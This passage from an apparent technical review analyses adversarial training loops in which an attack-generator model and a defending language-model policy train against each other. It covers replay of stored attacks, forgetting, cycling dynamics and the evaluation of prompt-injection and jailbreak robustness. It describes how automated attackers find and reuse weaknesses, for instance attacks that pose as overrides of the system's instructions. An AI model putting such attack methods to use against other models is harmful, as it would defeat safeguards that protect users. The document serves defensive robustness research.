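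Tseng and colleagues trained Go policies that kept their earlier defenses through nine rounds of alternating training. The researchers credit the *training window*, the store of recent games from which each update draws its examples. It was large enough to hold the policy's games from every earlier round, so the data still included games against the old adversaries. In the wind-farm arms race, the training data no longer included old adversaries after one iteration.

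Tseng and colleagues did not test this explanation by shrinking the window, and it does not fully account for their adversaries. Adversary training took many more steps, so all the games from one round had left the window by the end of the next, yet later adversaries still beat the earlier policies. All the adversaries used some version of the ring attack, and a ring that worked on the newest policy usually worked on older ones too. For the policies, stored games remain a likelier explanation than this kind of carryover, because a defense against one ring often failed against the next.

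### Replaying stored attacks

A developer can get the same protection deliberately by mixing stored examples into each new batch, a method called *replay*. In a coding experiment from *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget* (2026), ordinary supervised fine-tuning on a new task cut a Mistral model's accuracy on an old task from 100% to 5%. With replay, accuracy on the old task stayed at 98%, and the model learned the new task just as well. Replay protected the old task less completely on a separate set of stricter tests, where accuracy was 74% with replay and 4% without.

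Replay can reduce forgetting even when only a small share of the earlier data is stored. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on earlier tasks fell by 13.9 points after it was trained on later ones. Replaying the model's own answers to old prompts reduced the drop to 2.3 points with a replay budget of 1% and to 0.7 points with 10%. Across three models, this method led to 42% to 46% less forgetting than replaying the original training answers.

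Under GRPO, replaying a stored attack gives no training signal while the policy resists it and does its task equally well in every attempt. Once the defense weakens, some attempts fail and the signal returns. The extra rollouts use compute in every round, including the many rounds when they change nothing.

A long-running loop stores more attacks than it can replay, so it has to choose among them. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, train one chat model to play both attacker and defender, and keep a pool of attacks that beat it. Each stored attack $i$ gets the priority

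$$(1 - r_i) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i + 1}}$$

where $r_i$ is the defender's latest reward on that attack, $n_i$ the number of times the model has replayed it, $N$ the size of the pool, and $c$ a constant. The first term favors attacks that still work, and the second favors attacks that training has rarely revisited. On Qwen2.5-7B, six standard jailbreak methods succeeded 2.0% of the time on average against the full system. The rate was 4.2% without the priority rule and 5.1% without replay. On a Mistral model, removing replay raised the average by only about one point.

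Those tests used outside jailbreaks, not the model's own earlier attacks, so they show that replay improved robustness but not that it prevented forgetting. The design is poorly suited to preventing forgetting because the system deletes a stored attack as soon as the defender's reward on it passes a threshold. The defender therefore stops training on an attack when the fix begins to work, and resumes only if the attacker rediscovers it.

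*DACE* argues that a judge's latest score is too noisy to set priorities, since one lucky refusal can make a dangerous attack look harmless. It counts how often each stored attack has succeeded ($s$) and failed ($f$), and estimates the success rate as $(1+s)/(2+s+f)$. Before each round, it multiplies both counts by 0.9 so that older results count less as the policy changes. It then randomly draws a plausible success rate for each attack, with a wider spread where there is less evidence, and replays the attacks with the highest draws.

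But *DACE* also deletes solved attacks, only slightly later. An attack enters the pool with one success and no failures. If the policy refuses it in each of the next two rounds, the discounted counts become 0.81 successes and 1.9 failures, and the estimated success rate falls to 38%. This is below the default cutoff of 45%, and the attack now has enough trials to be deleted. A pool meant to prevent forgetting should keep some solved attacks and retest them occasionally.

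In *COPA*, Sood, Gungor and Rosing (2026) come closer to this. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on nine kinds of prompt injection, one after another, and stored pairs of safe and unsafe answers to earlier attacks. Before each new stage, they recomputed how strongly the model preferred each safe answer, then replayed the pairs with the weakest preference most often, so that weakening defenses got more training. After training, attacks succeeded 3.5% of the time, compared with 16.3% when they replayed the stored pairs uniformly.

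Little of that gap comes from forgetting. Sood and colleagues measure *backward transfer*, the final robustness against each earlier attack minus the robustness just after the model learned it. The score was +0.028 with weighted replay and +0.003 with uniform replay, so neither version forgot much on average. But the uniform version had less robustness to lose, because it was much weaker throughout, averaging 0.60 against 0.85. Sood and colleagues don't report a comparison without replay, so their results don't show how much forgetting replay prevented.

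### Clean tasks

Stored attacks do little to protect ordinary skills, so training also needs tasks without an attacker. *MAGIC* (2026), another loop for chat models, uses equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. In the Go loop, ordinary self-play took up an even larger share. Wallace and colleagues also mix standard tasks into the training of their generator, GPT-Red, so that it stays honest and good at following instructions and coding. Every attack-free task uses computation that could have gone to an attack. The wind-farm results suggest that the share of attack-free tasks should stay fixed as the number of stored opponents grows.

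### Whether reinforcement learning forgets less

The training method also affects how much a model forgets. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama and Qwen models on one task and tested them on others, including two safety datasets. Supervised fine-tuning caused severe forgetting, while reinforcement learning reached similar or better scores on the new task with little loss on the others. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found the same pattern in language models and a simulated robot.

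Both groups credit *on-policy data*, examples the model generates during training. Reinforcement learning makes some of the model's existing answers more likely and others less so, whereas supervised training can pull the model toward text it would never have written. The source of the data seems to matter more than the algorithm. In a toy image task, Shenfeld and colleagues computed the set of correct labels closest to the original model's predictions, and a model trained on those labels with supervised learning forgot even less than one trained with reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues greatly reduced forgetting in supervised training by having the current model write new examples at the start of each pass through the data. A developer who trains a policy on corrected runs could likewise have the current policy write the corrections.

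Models trained with reinforcement learning still forget when the tasks are harder or more varied. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that earlier tests used narrow tasks or old datasets that the models might already have seen. They trained a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model on five recent reasoning tasks in sequence. With GRPO, average accuracy fell from 59% just after training on each task to 48% after the whole sequence. With supervised training, it fell from 63% to 40%.

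The closest evidence on attacks comes from *COPA*. When Sood and colleagues replaced GRPO with DPO, which learns from stored pairs of answers, backward transfer fell to −0.231. This means the model lost an average of 23 points of robustness against earlier attacks, even with replay. The test covered only one model and a fixed series of attacks, but it suggests that a loop built on preference pairs needs especially careful checks on old attacks.

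### Penalizing distance from a reference model

Another common safeguard is a penalty for moving away from a frozen copy of the model. The developer subtracts

$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\mathrm{KL}\!\left(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\right)\right]$$

from the reward, where the KL divergence measures how differently the two models distribute probability over possible answers to input $x$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The cost is slower learning, since the penalty resists useful changes as well as harmful ones.

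Researchers disagree about how much this penalty protects against forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues found that the divergence between the trained and original models, measured on the new task, predicts forgetting well. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in their toy task and 71% in language models. But Chen and colleagues removed the penalty from GRPO and saw little difference in most cases. Luo and colleagues found that the penalty consistently reduced learning on new tasks and did not reliably improve final accuracy.

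Luo and colleagues trace the problem to the inputs. The usual penalty compares the models on current data, while forgetting happens on old data. They prove that the loss on an old task is at most

$$B\sqrt{\frac{H}{2}\,\bar D}$$

where $B$ is the range of the reward, $H$ the maximum length of an answer in tokens, and $\bar D$ the average divergence per token between the old and new models on the *old* task. For a pass-or-fail reward and answers of 100 tokens, a divergence of 0.0001 guarantees a loss of at most 7 percentage points. A penalty on new inputs provides no such guarantee unless they closely resemble the old ones.

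Sood and colleagues use the model from before the first of their nine attack stages as the reference model. Penalizing the policy for moving away from that model may preserve its general skill, but it also pulls the policy back toward its behavior before the fixes. The penalty can protect a fix only if the reference model is a checkpoint that already has the fix and the comparison includes the attacks the fix stops, so the developer still has to store old attacks.

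Luo and colleagues propose a method that needs no stored data. It marks the weights that moved most during earlier tasks and penalizes further changes to them. Final accuracy on their five tasks was 67%, compared with 56% for the best standard method. Nobody has yet shown that their method preserves defenses against an adversary.

### Tests before release

None of these remedies guarantees that an old fix will keep working, so a developer should also test each release candidate against every stored generator and on clean tasks. These regression tests fill in the bottom row of the cross-play matrix. If an old weakness has returned, the developer can train further or release an earlier checkpoint. The tests need attacks held out from replay, because otherwise they will measure memorization.

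Retesting against old generators takes more work with each new one, and small samples produce false alarms. Suppose a defense still holds an old generator to a 2% success rate. In a test of 100 attacks, five or more will succeed about 5% of the time by chance. With 20 such generators, a developer who treats five successes as a warning should expect roughly one false alarm per release, and needs a second, larger test to distinguish it from a real decline in the defense.

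### Stored attacks and stored generators

A stored attack is a fixed piece of text that worked on an older policy. Wallace and colleagues trained an early generator against nine frozen policies, then tried the attacks that had beaten one policy on the other eight, where they often failed. A new policy that resists a stored attack may therefore still have the underlying weakness. It may resist only because the text no longer fits the way the policy works, or because it has learned to recognize that particular text.

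A stored generator can write a new attack for the task at hand, and if it can query the policy, it can revise the attack until it works. In Man and colleagues' system, saved attackers get five attempts and read each refusal before trying again. The difference from a recorded attack is even clearer in the wind farm, where the adversary chooses its errors step by step as the turbines turn. A recording of those errors would soon stop matching the behavior of a controller that turned the turbines differently.

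The drawback is the extra compute, since the developer has to run a second model for every attack and often several trial runs of the policy. A frozen generator can also become obsolete. For example, KataGo's May 2023 network defended well against the original Go adversary. But because the researchers still had the adversary's weights, they could train the adversary further against that network until it won almost half its games.

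## Cycles between generator and policy

A policy can drop an old defense because the latest attack calls for a different one, not because it has forgotten anything. The generator can then return to the old attack, and this cycle can repeat indefinitely, with each side winning its own training phase and neither getting any better.

### One lap of the small game

Suppose a developer alternates between training the generator and the policy in the game of email and web attacks, and runs each phase until the side being trained reaches its best response. At the start, the policy guards email and the generator sends email attacks.

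| Phase | Side in training | New choice | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Generator | Web attack | 20% | 80% |
| 2 | Policy | Guard web | 80% | 20% |
| 3 | Generator | Email attack | 20% | 80% |
| 4 | Policy | Guard email | 80% | 20% |

After phase 4, the generator and the policy are back where they started. If the developer releases the policy now, web attacks will succeed against it 80% of the time. The training curves still look excellent because each phase moved the attack success rate 60 points in favor of the side being trained.

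"Guard both" would limit either attack to 30%, but the policy never chooses it because guarding both is never the best response to the latest attack alone.

### Cycles from the game and cycles from the training

Short-sighted training causes that cycle, because the game contains a policy that would end it. Without "guard both", the generator has, for each remaining defense, an attack that succeeds 80% of the time, so neither defense is stable. At equilibrium the policy picks between the two at random with equal odds, which holds any attack to 50%. A policy that commits to one defense at a time will cycle in this smaller game, and better training can't fix that because no single defense is stable. The developer has to make the policy randomize or give it a new ability.

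A language-model agent reads the email or web page before it acts, so it can handle each one well regardless of how often the other carries an attack. A capable enough model should therefore be able to guard both. Forced cycles are more likely when two situations look the same to the agent. For example, an email might ask the agent to send an invoice to a new address, with nothing to show whether the sender is the user's accountant or an impostor. The agent fails on forged emails if it complies and on genuine ones if it refuses. A generator that can exploit either response could drive the policy back and forth between complying and refusing.

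Forgetting can also cause cycles when two defenses are compatible but training on one overwrites the weights the other depends on. A developer can look for the cause by training a copy of the policy on both attacks at once. If the copy resists both, the training procedure caused the cycle. If it doesn't, either the model lacks the capacity to learn both defenses or the game makes the cycle unavoidable.

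### Small steps circle the equilibrium

Real training moves in small steps instead of jumping to a best response. In the game without "guard both", let $x$ be the policy's chance of guarding email minus one half, and $y$ the generator's chance of sending a web attack minus one half. The attack success rate is then

$$0.5 + 1.2\,xy$$

If the policy always guards email and the generator always attacks by web, both numbers are 0.5 and the formula gives 80%. The constants affect only the scale, so it is enough to study the objective $xy$, which the policy minimizes and the generator maximizes. The equilibrium is $x = y = 0$.

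If both sides take a gradient step of size $\eta$ at the same moment, the updates are

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta\, y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta\, x_t$$

The combined step is at right angles to the line joining the pair to the equilibrium, so it carries them around the equilibrium instead of toward it. By Pythagoras's theorem,

$$x_{t+1}^2 + y_{t+1}^2 = (1+\eta^2)\,(x_t^2 + y_t^2)$$

With $\eta = 0.1$, the squared distance from equilibrium grows by 1% per step. After 100 steps it is $1.01^{100} \approx 2.70$ times as large, and the distance itself is 1.64 times as large. A pair that starts 10 percentage points from equilibrium circles it about one and a half times and ends more than 16 points away. Smaller steps slow the outward drift but don't reverse it. With $\eta = 0.01$, the pair takes about 1,000 steps to make the same number of turns, and the squared distance grows by 10.5%.

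The order of the updates also matters. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gidel, Berard and colleagues, 2018) studied this objective as a model of image generators trained against a network that is trained to detect fakes. Its formulas give the following results for $\eta = 0.1$ and a starting squared distance of 1.

| Update rule | Squared distance after 100 steps |
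|---|---|
| Both sides at once | 2.70 |
| One side after the other | Between 0.90 and 1.11 |
| Both at once, with a look-ahead | 0.37 |

When the sides take turns updating, the second responds to the first's new position, so $x^2 + y^2 - \eta xy$ stays constant and the pair travels around an ellipse forever. Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019) prove that strategies stay bounded and cycle this way in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*. *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) compares simultaneous and alternating updates in games with many weights whose objective has the same product form. Simultaneous updates diverge at any step size, while alternating updates stay bounded if the steps are small enough.

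With a look-ahead, each side computes where an ordinary step would take the pair and uses the gradient from that point. This multiplies the squared distance by $1 - \eta^2 + \eta^4$ per step, so the pair spirals inward. The method needs two gradients per update, but Gidel and colleagues give a version that computes only one new gradient by reusing the previous look-ahead gradient.

### Why the average can settle when the latest version does not

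*Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) studies learners with a longer memory. Each side keeps a running total of what every option would have earned so far and favors the options with the highest totals. A *regularizer*, a term that favors spreading probability over several options, keeps each side from putting all its probability on the leading one. In one common version, an option's probability is proportional to the exponential of its total.

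"Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning" proves that follow-the-regularized-leader learners are recurrent in any two-player zero-sum game with an equilibrium in which both players use every option. That is, almost every path of play returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. A quantity that acts like a distance from equilibrium stays constant, so play can't settle at the equilibrium. Changing the regularizer alters the shape of the path but doesn't stop the cycling. The proof treats time as continuous, which removes the outward drift that finite steps can add.

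On average, the same learners do nearly as well as the best fixed choice in hindsight, and the gap shrinks in proportion to $1/t$ over time $t$, whatever the opponent does. When this holds for both sides of a zero-sum game, their average strategies approach equilibrium. On the circle around $x = y = 0$, for example, $x$ is above zero as often as below, so its average tends to zero although $x$ keeps moving. Averaging works only if the path stays bounded. Gidel and colleagues show that the average converges when the sides take turns updating but diverges when they update simultaneously, because each lap is then wider than the last.

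The average policy picks one of its past versions at random before each task. The latest checkpoint does not have the average policy's guarantee. The average policy can also be hard to compress into one network, because averaging the weights of several networks does not average their behavior.

Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove that when the equilibrium leaves some options unused, play instead moves toward the options that appear in equilibria, and any remaining cycle involves only those. In the full email and web game, "guard both" is the policy's only equilibrium choice, so these learners find it. Whatever the generator sends, the failure rates of "guard email" and "guard web" add up to 100%, so they average 50%. "Guard both" fails 30% of the time, and its total advantage over that average keeps growing.

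A learner that takes every past attack into account thus solves the game in which a learner that responds only to the latest attack keeps cycling. This suggests that long training phases, which let the policy adapt fully to the latest attack, are riskier than short ones. But the theorem assumes exact payoffs and a separate probability for every option, and a neural network trained on samples has neither.

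### Pulling both sides toward a reference

Another way to stop the circling is to penalize each side for moving away from a fixed reference strategy. Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020), in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games*, change the reward of side $i$ for its action $a$ against the opponent's action $b$ to

$$r^i(a,b) - \lambda \log\frac{\pi^i(a)}{\mu^i(a)} + \lambda \log\frac{\pi^{-i}(b)}{\mu^{-i}(b)}$$

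Here $\pi^i$ is the side's current strategy, $\mu^i$ is its reference strategy, and $-i$ marks the opponent. The first logarithm penalizes a side for giving an action more probability than its reference does. The second adds the opponent's penalty to the side's reward, which keeps the game zero-sum. With these two terms, play converges instead of cycling, but to the equilibrium of the altered game.

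A simpler penalty shows the size of the shift. In the $xy$ game, charge each side $\lambda/2$ times the square of its distance from its reference. The pair then comes to rest at a point whose distance from the true equilibrium is

$$\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{1+\lambda^2}}$$

times the distance of the reference pair. For $\lambda = 1$ this is 71%, and for $\lambda = 0.1$ it is 10%. A strong pull settles the pair quickly in the wrong place, while a weak pull ends closer to the right place but lets the pair circle for longer.

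Perolat and colleagues avoid this tradeoff by solving the penalized game, using the solution as the new reference, and repeating. With $\lambda = 1$ in the $xy$ game, each repetition removes 29% of the remaining distance to the equilibrium, so about 3% of the initial distance is left after ten. They prove that, with their own penalty, this procedure converges to the original game's equilibrium.

Language-model loops often include a similar penalty but keep the reference policy fixed. For example, Liu and colleagues penalize drift from the initial checkpoint with a coefficient of 0.01. If the theory applies to these loops, the penalty should dampen cycles but leave the policy partway between its behavior before safety training and the equilibrium.

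### Strength and matchups

Most games allow some real progress and some cycling. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) prove in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that a large class of games splits exactly into these two parts. In a *transitive* game, every agent has a rating $f$, and the result of $v$ against $w$ is the difference $f(v) - f(w)$. In a *cyclic* game, every agent's results average to zero across all opponents, so any strength against one opponent comes with a weakness against another. Self-play trains an agent against its own latest version. This relies on the transitive part, in which a version that beats the last one also beats all earlier ones.

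The theorem covers symmetric games, where both players choose from the same strategies. A generator and a policy have different roles, but the game becomes symmetric if two developers each bring a generator and a policy, and each generator attacks the other developer's policy. The split then separates average strength from the effects of particular matchups. In the email and web game, "guard both" fails 30% of the time on average and each specialist fails 50%, so the difference in strength is 20 points. The remaining variation comes from matchups, with "guard email" failing 30 points less often than its average against email attacks and 30 points more often against web attacks.

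A best response to the latest attack gets the full 30-point matchup advantage, which outweighs the 20-point difference in strength. If "guard both" failed only 15% of the time, it would beat the specialists even against a single attack, and the cycle would end. Without "guard both", the two remaining defenses are equally strong and differ only in their matchups.

A nonzero cyclic part doesn't prove that a cycle exists. Suppose A beats B by 10 points, B beats C by 10, and A beats C by 10. The ranking is consistent, but no set of ratings has differences that match all three margins, and the remainder counts as cyclic. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) uses a looser definition, in which a game is fully transitive if it contains no cycles, and argues that real games fall between fully transitive and fully cyclic. A developer worried about cycles should therefore look for reversals, where an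 old attack beats a new policy and an earlier policy would have done better against it.

### The spinning top

Cycling may also become less of a problem as players get stronger. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that games people enjoy have the shape of a spinning top. Height represents skill, and the width at each height represents how many strategies of similar skill beat one another in cycles. The shape is widest at middling skill and narrows toward the strongest play.

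Cycles among strategies of intermediate skill can be very long. "Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that Go contains a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. Each strategy in the construction uses its early moves to signal an identity number, and the two players then steer the game to the result that a prearranged table assigns to that pair. Nobody trying to win would play this way, so the proof shows how long cycles can be but not how often they occur in training.

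To test this, they sampled about 1,000 players per game by varying how deeply a search program looked ahead, and included some that tried to lose. Tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and the other real games they tested showed the expected shape. They then simulated learning against a set of opponents, repeatedly replacing the oldest opponent with the weakest player that beat the set on average. Training cycled when the set was small, but above a critical size it reached the strongest player in almost every game.

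If attack and defense share this shape, a loop that starts from a capable model should cycle less, but they may not share it. In Colonel Blotto, a game where players divide forces among several battlefields, the number of strategies a player must mix kept growing with skill. A policy that must spread limited attention over many kinds of attack could be in a similar position.

Even a superhuman program can be part of a cycle. In Go, KataGo beats human amateurs, amateurs beat the cyclic adversary, and the adversary beat KataGo in 97% of games. Either cycles are more common among strong Go players than the spinning-top model predicts, or KataGo was further from perfect play than its record against people suggested.

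Some adversarial loops seem to favor generalists. *Digital Red Queen* (2026) used language models to evolve programs for Core War, a game in which programs fight inside a simulated computer. The study reports pressure toward a single general-purpose behavior. Core War has no separate attacker and defender, so the result may not carry over to prompt injection.

### Safety at equilibrium

Cycling matters because the main theoretical guarantee for these loops applies only at equilibrium. Under Liu and colleagues' safety theorem, if the reward model scores a plain refusal at least 0, then a defender at Nash equilibrium responds to every prompt with an answer that also scores at least 0. If a loop keeps circling the equilibrium without reaching it, the theorem doesn't cover any of its checkpoints.

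*MAGIC* argues that a Nash equilibrium guarantees safety only on average. This objection holds when the defender randomizes its responses. Suppose the attacker always sends a harmful request on which the defender's best option is to refuse, for a score of 0. On another prompt, the defender gives an excellent answer (+1) 60% of the time and an unsafe one (−1) 40% of the time, averaging 0.2. The attacker has no reason to switch to that prompt, since the defender would score higher on it, so the defender never receives it and has no incentive to improve its answers there. The pair is at equilibrium, but an outsider who tries the second prompt gets an unsafe answer 40% of the time.

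*MAGIC* therefore aims for a *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, in which the defender gives a best response to every possible prompt, including those the attacker never sends. If every prompt has a safe fallback, such as a refusal, then every response this defender might give is safe. This guarantee is stronger, but it follows from the defender's best responses alone, whatever the attacker's strategy. Such a defender is hard to train because training improves responses only to the prompts it includes and to similar ones. *MAGIC* acknowledges that an exact solution is generally infeasible for language models and instead updates one side while freezing the other. If each update runs until that side reaches a best response, this procedure produces the cycle in the email and web game.

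The objectives used in training also differ from those in the theorems. Liu and colleagues add rewards for correct formatting and for keeping each request's original intent. They interpret these rewards as limits on which attackers and defenders the game allows, and give as one example that the defender must not refuse harmless requests. But their proof compares the equilibrium defender with one that refuses everything, which this limit forbids. A defender that refuses only harmful requests could replace it in the proof if it could always tell harmful requests from harmless ones, but the ambiguous invoice email shows why an agent may not be able to.

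### Signs of cycling in language-model loops

Wallace and colleagues looked for these dynamics in controlled runs on tasks where an attack tries to make a model break a higher-ranked instruction. The attack success rate repeatedly rose and dipped as the generator found a strategy, the policy learned to resist it, and the generator moved on to another. The cycle in the email and web game would produce the same curve, so the dips alone are not enough to distinguish progress from cycling.

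Two other findings suggest progress rather than cycling. Simple attacks, such as pretending to override the system's instructions, appeared early in training. Imitations of the model's own reasoning emerged only later and tended to be stronger, so the generator was not merely reusing old attacks. Later generators also did better against nearly every saved policy, old or new. The small game's cross-play matrix, shown here as attack success rates, is very different.

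| Policy | Generator after phase 1 (web) | Generator after phase 3 (email) | Generator after phase 5 (web) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start (guard email) | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| After phase 2 (guard web) | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| After phase 4 (guard email) | 80% | 20% | 80% |

A cycle produces a checkerboard of results across pairings of generators and policies, with no generator best against every policy. The OpenAI results look much more like a transitive game, at least for the generators. Policies could still cycle while generators improve, but their average robustness to held-out direct prompt injections rose roughly steadily during training, whereas a large cycle should have caused repeated drops.

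The other cross-play results are more mixed. Man and colleagues tested four attackers, saved in sequence, against the original guardrail and its four updated versions. Average attack success fell from 51.0% to 36.5% after the first update and 32.7% after the second, then stayed between 32.7% and 37.5%. The third attacker was the strongest against the first three guardrails, but the second attacker was strongest against the next guardrail and the fourth attacker against the last. These reversals would be expected if an attacker's strength depended on which guardrail it faced, and a cycle is one possible explanation for the plateau. But the tests used only 65 cases, all from the training set, so a single case changes an attacker's success rate by 1.5 points, and small differences between attackers could be noise.

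Zhang and colleagues also found that the ranking of attackers depended on the defender. Six attackers succeeded between 15.1% and 31.3% of the time against a policy that continued co-training without the final supervised stage. Against the finished policy, all six succeeded less than 0.5% of the time. A "guard both" policy would ideally reach this position, where nearly every attack fails and it hardly matters which attacker the policy faces.

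A falling attack success rate is easier to misread when each generator faces only the current policy. In Yang and colleagues' system, the rate dropped from 29.4% to 3.2% over ten rounds. With a fixed set of attacks, it fell faster, from 40.4% to 4.5% in three rounds. When only the generator trained, the rate rose from 27.3% to 66.2%, so the generator could learn. These results are consistent with steady progress, but they don't show whether the last policy would still resist the generators from the early rounds.

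A rising attack success rate can also mislead, because the policy may be getting safer at the same time. *CHASE* (2026) ran three rounds of co-training on a chat model, and the attacker's success rate rose from 51% to 62% to 76%. Over the same rounds, the attacks drew less harmful answers. Their score on StrongREJECT, which measures how useful an answer is for a harmful purpose, fell from 0.47 to 0.22. The policy's own score against five held-out attacks also improved, from 0.272 to 0.162 to 0.115.

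### What checkpoint comparisons can miss

A full cross-play matrix can reveal a cycle among the saved checkpoints, but it can't rule out cycles that include policies nobody saved. If a developer saves rock and paper but never scissors, paper looks stronger than rock. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that it is always possible that an agent that seems inferior belongs to a cycle whose other members nobody has observed. The three rounds in *CHASE* could not reveal a cycle that takes five rounds.

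Saving policies infrequently can also hide a cycle. If the developer in the email and web game saves a policy only after phases 4, 8 and 12, every saved copy guards email and training looks stable. Averaging results across attacks hides the cycle too. "Guard email" and "guard web" both fail 50% of the time across the two attacks, so average robustness stays flat while the policy switches between them. To see the cycle, the developer needs frequent checkpoints and separate results for each kind of attack.

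Even a matrix with no reversals gives little evidence about attacks outside it. After nine rounds, the Go policy beat all its earlier adversaries but still lost to newly trained ones. A developer can cover some of these missing attacks by training new generators against several saved policies and adding those generators to the matrix. Balduzzi and colleagues suggest training against random mixtures of opponents, which should eventually uncover the missing strategies, but they don't estimate how long that would take.

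## Learning against an opponent that keeps changing

A changing opponent makes each update less reliable, even when the loop is making progress. Most reinforcement learning algorithms assume a *stationary* environment, in which the same action in the same situation always has the same chance of success. The generator is part of the policy's environment because it decides what appears on the web page. When the generator learns, that environment changes, so the policy's task is *nonstationary*. The generator faces the same problem because the policy it attacks is changing too.

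### What goes out of date

Many algorithms subtract a *baseline*, usually a prediction of the average result, from each reward. Suppose the policy resists 80% of attacks, so the baseline is 0.8, and then the generator improves until the policy resists only 50%. Resisting an attack now counts as +0.2 and failing as −0.8, instead of the +0.5 and −0.5 that a correct baseline of 0.5 would give. The old baseline doesn't bias the update as long as it is the same for every action, but it adds noise, raising the average squared difference between reward and baseline from 0.25 to 0.34. Outdated predictions can bias the update when an algorithm also uses them in place of rewards it has not yet seen, as many methods for long tasks do.

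GRPO avoids stale baselines because it computes a new one from each group of attempts. It can still run into trouble if it reuses old rollouts, which record how the policy did against an earlier generator. To correct for changes on both sides, an algorithm would have to weight each rollout by

$$\frac{g_{\text{new}}(x)}{g_{\text{old}}(x)} \cdot \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}$$

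where $x$ is the attack and $y$ the policy's response. When GRPO trains the policy, it uses only the second ratio. Suppose 80% of the attacks in a stored batch came by email and 20% by web page, and the generator has since reversed those shares. The email rollouts should then count a quarter as much and the web rollouts four times as much. If the generator has found an attack that the batch doesn't contain, no weighting will help. Replaying stored attacks avoids part of this problem, because the policy produces a new response to each one.

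### Why the training curve stops measuring progress

As before, $L(\theta, \phi)$ is the attack success rate of generator $\phi$ against policy $\theta$. If a prime marks the versions after one round of training, the change over the round is

$$L(\theta', \phi') - L(\theta, \phi) = \underbrace{[L(\theta', \phi) - L(\theta, \phi)]}_{\text{policy's progress}} + \underbrace{[L(\theta', \phi') - L(\theta', \phi)]}_{\text{generator's progress}}$$

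The training curve shows only the combined effect of the policy's training and the generator's. If the policy's training cuts the failure rate from 40% to 25% and the generator's training brings it back to 40%, the curve is flat, just as it would be if neither had learned anything.

In Tava's experiments, attacks over the last four generator updates succeeded 57% to 65% of the time against a learning policy and 51% to 67% against a frozen one. You couldn't tell from these rates that only one policy was learning. But when both final generators attacked the same untrained model, the one trained against the learning policy succeeded 84% of the time and the other 67%. The first generator was stronger, and its policy's training had probably offset much of that strength. The evidence is limited because each condition had only one run and the test against the untrained model used different requests.

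### When one side wins almost every time

Learning can also stall because one side has become too strong, since a GRPO group whose outcomes all match teaches nothing. If each of 16 independent attempts succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of a match is

$$p^{16} + (1-p)^{16}$$

| Chance that an attempt succeeds | All 16 outcomes match | The group carries a signal |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 85.1% | 14.9% |
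| 4% | 52.0% | 48.0% |
| 40% | 0.03% | 99.97% |

The formula is symmetric, so a generator that succeeds 99% of the time loses as much signal as one that succeeds 1% of the time. At a 1% success rate, a group would need 69 attempts for an even chance of at least one success.

In the three runs of *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, the median success rate rose from 4.2% over the first three updates to 40.1% over the last three. The share of groups with a signal rose from 39% to 89%. For those success rates, the formula predicts about 50% and almost 100%. The real shares are probably lower because some requests are much harder than others. A generator might succeed half the time on one request and never on another, so no group for the second request gives a signal.

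When few attacks succeed, the training signal is noisy as well as weak. If one attack in a group of 16 succeeds, its advantage is about 3.9, while each failure gets about −0.26. Tava found that groups with a single success supplied 45% to 66% of the positive advantage in the first three updates of these runs, but only 2% to 8% in the last three. Early training therefore depended heavily on a few attacks, some of which may have succeeded by luck or because a judge made a mistake.

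Which side tends to dominate depends on the task. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the policy dominates when both chat models start untrained, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing good ones. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* (Zhai, Luo and colleagues, 2022) describes the reverse problem in physical systems that are hard to stabilize, where learning to disrupt the system is easier than learning to control it. An overly strong adversary can make the final policy less robust in these systems.

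### Giving both sides a head start

One remedy is to train a weak side before the contest begins. *Secure Tug-of-War (SecTOW)* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this for both sides of a loop that trains a chat model to refuse harmful requests that combine an image and text. At first the model rarely refuses, so most of the groups of responses that GRPO compares would contain no refusal to reward. A short period of supervised training teaches it to refuse some of the time. The generator starts by attacking the original, undefended model, where it succeeds often enough to learn. The two sides then take turns training with GRPO for three rounds.

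Dai and colleagues tested this "cold start" by removing it and keeping the total number of training steps the same. The table shows attack success rates on two standard collections of attacks.

| Version of the model | JailBreakV-28k | MM-SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.2% | 67.3% |
| Short supervised training only | 12.0% | 42.8% |
| Loop without the cold start | 9.3% | 42.0% |
| Full loop | 0.6% | 3.0% |

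Without the cold start, the loop did little better than the short supervised training alone. The effect is large, but the experiment removed the cold start from both sides at once, so it doesn't show which side needed it.

Dai and colleagues also stop training when the variety of the generator's attacks falls by 10% or when the policy refuses 5% of harmless requests. Removing the variety check did almost as much damage as removing the cold start, with attack success rates of 9.1% and 37.4%. The generator still earned high rewards, but its attacks were repetitive and the policy learned little from them.

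### Schedules, step sizes and rewards

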